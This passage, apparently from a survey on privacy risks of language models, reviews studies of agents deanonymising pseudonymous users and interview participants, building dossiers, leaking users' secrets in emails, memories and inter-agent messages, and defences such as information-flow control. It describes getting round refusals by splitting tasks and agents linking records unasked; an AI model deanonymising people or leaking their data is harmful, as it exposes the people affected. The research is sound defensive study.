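The models may have seen the test accounts and the names behind them in training, in which case some of the successes would be memorisation. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training collections include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They point out that recall at 99% precision on the LinkedIn task rose from 36.0% to 45.1% when the model did more reasoning, which memorisation alone would not explain. This is weak evidence, since longer reasoning could also help a model retrieve memorised information. They add that the threat to users is the same either way.

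In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested the question more directly by switching off web search. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and whose details were on public web pages. With search, the best systems identified about 48% of these people. Without it, three open models still identified 15% to 28%, so a good part of the attack relied on what the models had learned in training. Many of these people were journalists, filmmakers or company founders, who are more likely to appear in training data than a teacher with a cookery hobby. An attacker trying to identify saltmarsh would probably depend on search. That may be enough if the right page exists, because when a search result contained the person's name, the systems identified them 91.2% of the time.

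### Scientists in published interviews

The best-known case involving people who had not made their identities public began in December 2025, when Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search matched six of these to particular publications, some of which were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

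Nobody has published the true identities, so these results rest on judgement. Li checked the matches by hand against details such as methods, timelines and the make-up of the team. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 of the scientists and believe they succeeded with nine, while the transcripts contradicted two further answers. Wen and Li ran their attack once on all 1,250 interviews, then repeated it on those for which it had named someone. They kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43, or 3.4% of the interviews. Agreement between runs filters out random errors, but not mistakes that the system repeats.

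The interviews contained things people might not say under their own names. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and others described uses of AI that may break a journal's rules. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That consent matters, but participants could hardly have judged a risk that depends on later papers and better models. A project unpublished at the time of the interview may become identifiable when its paper appears.

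### From a name to a dossier

Once an attacker has a name, an agent can collect information about that person from the web. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that produced profiles for under $3 each on 30 computer scientists and 30 volunteers from other backgrounds, all of whom had consented. For the scientists, the version that used Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about 96 facts per person, compared with 15 for human experts who spent 18 minutes on each person. About 7 of the agent's 96 facts were wrong, while the experts made no errors. Academics have unusually large public records, so the agent would find fewer facts about many other people.

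Some of the facts the agent found were not on any single page. For one volunteer, it combined posts from cafés near a workplace in one city, regular weekend posts from another city, and reviews of expensive restaurants. From these it worked out the person's weekly journey, the location of the family home and an approximate income. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked. Deleting one post would have done little, because each was harmless on its own and the agent relied on the pattern across all of them.

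### Limits on data, refusals and rewriting

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms could limit how fast outsiders can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder anyone who needs a pool of 89,000 accounts to search, but not the forum member, who can read saltmarsh's posts one by one. They also would not protect data already in circulation, such as the public archives from which the researchers took some of the Reddit comments they studied.

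Model refusals provide some protection against direct requests. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to identify anyone, average accuracy on 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a system withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and many of the replies described the person closely enough for someone else to identify them. As with questions about single traits, an attacker can also switch to an open model or split the task into harmless-looking steps, as Li did.

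Privacy instructions may be more useful for preventing accidental identification. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables with one person in common and asked an ordinary business question. In one set of 20 cases, Claude 4.5 linked the person's records in 16, although nobody had asked it to. Across the ordinary requests, a privacy instruction stopped nearly all of this linking, and task completion fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user named a target, the instruction again stopped nearly all the linking, but task completion fell from 99% to 45%.

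Organisations that publish text can rewrite it first to make people harder to identify. Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an earlier attack had linked to a person or small group. After standard software had masked names and similar details, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the people. After a language model had rewritten the passages that an attacker could use, the attacking models identified between zero and seven. The rewritten interviews kept 72% to 76% of the information the researchers wanted to preserve, compared with 96% after masking. A method based on differential privacy, at its strictest setting, left nobody identifiable but preserved none of the information.

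People can protect themselves by posting less, but starting again under a new name may not help much. In the Reddit test with a one-year gap, the attack used interests and circumstances that had stayed the same to match 38.4% of users to their earlier comments at 99% precision. Those users had no reason to disguise themselves, but someone who changes only their username is in much the same position.

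## Leaks of what users tell an assistant or let it read

Someone who wants to unmask saltmarsh has to work from public posts. An assistant that saltmarsh uses every day may have access to far more, including emails, a calendar and medical letters, and the company that runs it may keep every conversation. These details are in the model's context or the company's records, so defences against memorisation do not protect them. The assistant can pass them on while doing a task, or someone can obtain the company's records without involving the model.

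### Contextual integrity

An assistant must pass on some information to be useful, so a test of leakage needs a rule for which disclosures are wrong. Many researchers take this rule from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory describes any transfer of information by five parameters, as Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues explain in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023). The table applies these parameters to an invented case in which Marta Lindqvist has epilepsy.

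| Parameter | Proper | Improper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Marta | Marta |
| Type of information | Her diagnosis | Her diagnosis |
| Sender | Marta | Marta's assistant |
| Recipient | Her doctor | Her employer |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, for treatment | In an email about a day off, without her agreement |

The diagnosis is the same in both columns, so a filter that only looks for sensitive words could not tell the two cases apart.

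Whether an assistant should share information can depend on a single parameter, such as where it found the information. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tells John's manager that John is talking to other companies about a job. This is wrong if the assistant found the information in John's calendar, but it would be acceptable if the information came from the transcript of a meeting that the manager had attended.

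### Secrets in summaries and emails

In a talk, Mireshghallah describes an email in which a model told a group to keep their gifts a surprise but revealed everyone's gift. ConfAIde, a test that Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues published in 2023, measures this kind of mistake at four levels of difficulty. At the first two, a model rates how sensitive a type of information is and whether people would accept a particular use of it. At the third, one character has told another a secret, and the model writes what the confidant says to someone who would benefit from hearing it.

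At the fourth level, three people in a meeting discuss a colleague's secret, such as a health problem, and agree that the colleague must not find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins, and the model writes a summary for all the participants. GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, although the prompt told them to protect privacy. Over ten tries per meeting, GPT-4 leaked at least once in 80% of the meetings. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help. There were only 20 meetings, all written by GPT-4, so the percentages are rough.

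At the third level, the models revealed secrets even though they seemed able to identify when sharing was unacceptable. ChatGPT revealed the secret at least once in ten tries in 93% of the stories, but when asked whether sharing would be acceptable, it was wrong only 4% of the time.

PrivacyLens looked for the same gap in agents. Shao and colleagues used US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions by paid volunteers to collect 493 situations in which sharing information would be wrong. GPT-4 turned each situation into a short story and then into a record of an agent reading simulated emails, calendars and notes. Each record stopped before the last step, usually an email or message, which the tested model had to write.

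When asked whether a disclosure was acceptable, GPT-4 answered correctly 97.6% of the time, but it leaked private information in 26.4% of the messages it wrote. An instruction to protect privacy reduced this only to 24.5%. Llama 3 70B leaked slightly more often with the same instruction (39.2%) than without it (36.5%).

These figures may overstate the gap between knowing and doing. The right answer to every PrivacyLens question was "no", as it was in ConfAIde, so a model that disapproved of all sharing would have scored 100% without understanding any of the cases. The leak rates don't have this problem, but PrivacyLens deliberately gave the agent vague instructions and placed tempting details where it would find them. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary request causes a leak.

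Newer agents complete more of their tasks but still leak. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer, and 12 of them leaked in more than half of their scenarios. Among the agents that completed more than three quarters of their tasks, the leak rate excluding refusals ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 refused only 1.7% of the scenarios, so an agent can leak relatively little while rarely refusing. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, simulated office work and found violations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model.

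The software a model runs in also affects how often it leaks. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks when it ran inside Claude Code and in 43.6% when it ran inside OpenClaw, another agent program. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 45.0% with OpenAI's own software for building agents. All three combinations completed about 97% of ordinary tasks. Repeating the runs raised the share of tasks with at least one leak to 46.0%, 58.0% and 54.1%, respectively.

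### Saved memories

Many assistants save facts from earlier conversations and put them in the context of later ones. This gives the model more to leak, and the user may have forgotten that the information is there.

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten users with an average of 147 personal details each. They gave the models all of a user's details as saved memories and set roughly 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. The average task required about seven of the details, and about 84 were clearly inappropriate to share. The researchers did not score the rest because it was less clear whether those details belonged in the message.

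They measured the violation rate, which is the share of a user's details that the model reveals at least once in a task where it should withhold them. The model gave five replies per task. They also measured completeness, which is the average share of the necessary details that the model includes.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
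| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

GPT-5's violation rate of 25.1% is the share of a user's details that had come out in the wrong place after all the tasks and repeats, not the share of messages that contained a leak. The rate was 0.1% after one task with one reply, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. Small risks add up over repeated tries, as they do in extraction. A detail with a 1% chance of appearing in any one reply has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred replies.

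The models often chose the right subject but included too many details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial details it needed and 14.3% of those it should have left out. One message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. When told to share less, the models committed fewer violations but also left out more of the necessary details. In a test on one Qwen model, a version that reasoned before answering committed fewer violations with almost no loss of completeness.

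GPT-5 also labelled which details were appropriate for each task, which may have improved its own score. To limit disputes, the researchers kept only the labels that stayed the same when GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy. The rates leave out hints and partial disclosures, because the model that checked the messages counted a detail only if the message stated it in full. A reply can also give away a secret without mentioning it, as *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found with numbers that models had to keep confidential.

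### Leaks before the final answer

Suppose Marta's assistant searches a hotel site for "quiet room for guest with epilepsy" and then tells her only the hotel's name and price. A filter on the final answer would find nothing wrong, but the hotel site would already have her diagnosis. Agents also retrieve documents, write notes to memory and send messages to other agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that something an agent saves in one session can come up in another, even with a different user.

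El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured such leaks in systems where one agent divides up a task and gives part of it to another. In one healthcare system they had examined, the user received a harmless appointment confirmation, but one agent had sent another the patient's complete medical record. For the main test, they ran five models on 1,000 cases from healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical case had 29 sensitive details, and the task required only three of them. They ran each case once with a single agent and once with two.

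| Where unnecessary details appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Any of these, two agents | 68.9% |

With two agents, the final answer leaked less often but the system as a whole leaked more. In 41.7% of all runs, information leaked elsewhere but not in the final answer. A check on the final answer would have missed these runs, which were about 60% of the runs that leaked at all. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss.

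El Yagoubi and colleagues count any sensitive detail that the task does not need as a leak, even if nobody outside the system sees it. This includes messages between two agents in the same company, which are not obviously leaks. The standard is reasonable for a hospital, since health privacy rules limit internal sharing too, but strangers did not necessarily get the data in two thirds of the runs. Details sent to outside tools are a clearer problem. In a smaller test with 100 cases per model, the agents sent tools sensitive data in 62% to 86% of cases.

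Hostile text in a document or web page can also make an agent send private data to an attacker. Half of the AgentLeak cases included an attack, but attacks hardly changed the leak rate for messages between agents, which was 69.3% in the cases without one. A separate test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, found a rate of only 28% to 35%. The paper attributes this difference to the attacks, but its own breakdown shows they had little effect, so the rate for ordinary use remains uncertain.

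### Limiting what an agent can see and send

Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and passing on no more than a task requires. To arrange Marta's day off, an assistant needs her calendar but not her medical letters, and it can't leak the letters if it never receives them. But it is hard to decide in advance what a task will need, because people connect an assistant to their email so that it can find things they had not thought to mention.

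A system can also remove unnecessary details at each step. In the AgentLeak tests, filtering final answers reduced leaks in them from 48% to 1% but did not reduce leaks through internal messages and memory. El Yagoubi and colleagues then applied similar filtering to these internal channels in 120 cases. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed information that the filter had removed.

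Information-flow control follows data as it moves. Every piece of information has a label that says who may receive it, and anything an agent makes from several pieces inherits all their restrictions:

permitted recipients of the result = recipients permitted by every source.

If an assistant summarises a medical letter that only Marta and her doctor may see and a work calendar that only Marta and her employer may see, only Marta may see the summary. If the assistant tries to email it to her employer, a separate program blocks the email because the employer may not see the letter, regardless of how sensitive the summary sounds.

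The rule blocks too much if it is applied strictly. If the assistant read the letter while writing "Marta is away on Tuesday", that sentence would inherit the letter's restrictions, even though it contains nothing about her health. A practical system therefore needs a way to release safe text.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built such a system, FlowSeal, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. It labels records by where they came from, so the agent does not have to infer what is private. A program outside the model checks every attempt to write or share something. If necessary, the program uses a language model to judge whether the proposed text reveals a protected record. That model is not given the agent's conversation, so someone who persuades the agent to disclose a secret cannot persuade the checker in the same way.

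With FlowSeal, an agent leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items across eight ways of trying to extract them. FlowSeal scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues assumed that the tools were trustworthy and did not test hostile instructions hidden in documents, so the results do not cover those attacks. The checker's language model could also make mistakes. Even so, FlowSeal protects better than a privacy instruction in the prompt, which the model may fail to apply.

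Developers can also train the models themselves to make better decisions about what to disclose. In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) report reducing leakage on PrivacyLens by up to 12.32% at similar helpfulness. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training kept a small Qwen model's violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without it. Both studies used small models, and neither kind of training guarantees that a model will never disclose a particular secret.

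### What the provider keeps

The provider of a cloud chatbot normally receives every prompt in readable form. It decides how long to keep the conversation and what else to use it for, within the law and its own terms.

According to Mireshghallah and Li, by September 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all trained on consumers' chats by default, with some exceptions. Anthropic had just changed its policy. Previously, it trained only on conversations that users chose to share, and normally deleted chats after 30 days. Under the new terms, it trained on chats unless the user opted out, and kept them for up to five years. Google kept chats for 18 months by default. Business customers generally had better terms. Companies can change such terms at short notice, as Anthropic did, so these describe only 2025.

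Opting out of training or deleting a chat did not always stop a company from using or keeping it. If a user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI could train on the whole conversation, even if that user had opted out. Anthropic kept rated conversations for up to ten years. Google kept chats that its human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's "temporary" chats for up to 30 days.

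The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more a single breach can expose. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has about 60 times as much conversation on file under a five-year limit as under a 30-day limit. A chat used for training could also end up in the model's weights, but this is unlikely for text that occurs only once. The stored copy is the more direct risk because it is complete and may be linked to an account.

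### Shared links, open databases and courts

Users can make their own conversations public by accident. A share button typically creates a web page, and the user sends its address to a friend. Search engines may then list the page in their results unless the company blocks them. In terms of contextual integrity, a conversation the user meant for one recipient becomes available to anyone. This happened with the Grok conversations mentioned earlier. It had already happened in 2023, when Google's search engine listed shared conversations with the company's own chatbot, Bard.

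In other cases, such as DeepSeek's open database, the user has done nothing to share a conversation. Stolen passwords also expose conversations, because anyone who can log in to an account can read its saved chats. Mireshghallah and Li cite more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details for sale on criminal markets, though this figure doesn't measure how many conversations somebody read.

Courts can also override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a US federal court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumers uninvolved in the case, but not business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. It stopped applying to new chats in September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep those it had already set aside.

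In November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses lowers the risk for the people who wrote those chats, but the deanonymisation experiments show that other details can still identify someone. The main protection is that the lawyers and experts who receive the sample must keep it confidential.

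### Keeping conversations from the provider

The simplest protection is to keep less, because nobody can steal or subpoena a chat that no longer exists. Providers can run a chatbot this way, as they do for businesses with zero-retention agreements. But they use stored chats to improve their models and investigate misuse, and many users want to return to old conversations.

Ordinary encryption protects a chat on its way to the provider and on the provider's disks, but it does not hide the chat from the provider, which has the keys and decrypts the text so that the model can process it. A messaging app can use end-to-end encryption to keep messages from its provider because only the two people talking need to read them, but in a chatbot conversation the provider's computer is one of the two ends.

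Some forms of encryption allow a computer to work on data it cannot read. As a toy example, suppose a user wants a provider to double the number 12 without seeing it. The user adds a secret 50 and sends 62, the provider returns 124, and the user subtracts 100 to get 24. A language model is much harder to run this way, since the user doesn't know its weights and many of its steps are more complicated than multiplying by a fixed number. Methods that can handle such calculations exist, and a provider that used them would have no readable chats to lose in a breach or hand to a court. But they can require thousands of times as much computation, which is far too slow and expensive for the largest chatbots.

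Secure hardware is a compromise that requires less computation. A special processor decrypts the chat in a sealed area that the provider's staff cannot inspect, and proves to the user's device which software it is running. Apple has used such a system since 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones. Users still have to trust the hardware maker. A provider that fully adopted the design would also lose access to the chats it now uses for training and detecting misuse.

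Federated learning protects chats only when they are used for training. Each device trains its own copy of the model on the user's text and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central computer averages. These changes can still reveal something about the text. The method doesn't protect a prompt that the user sends to a cloud chatbot. It is also impractical for the largest models, which an ordinary phone can't load.

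A model that runs entirely on the user's device keeps prompts and answers away from the provider, but the largest models are too big for most devices. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits on a good phone, but Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 200 gigabytes. Companies also keep the weights of their best models private, so they would be reluctant to put them on customers' devices. A local model with access to email can still send a user's diagnosis to their employer.

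Mireshghallah and Li recommend combining the two, so that a small local model removes private details from a request before a larger cloud model receives it. This works well if Marta wants help with the wording of a letter, because the cloud model can do this without her name or address. It works less well if she asks whether a new medicine is safe for her, because a useful answer depends on her diagnosis.
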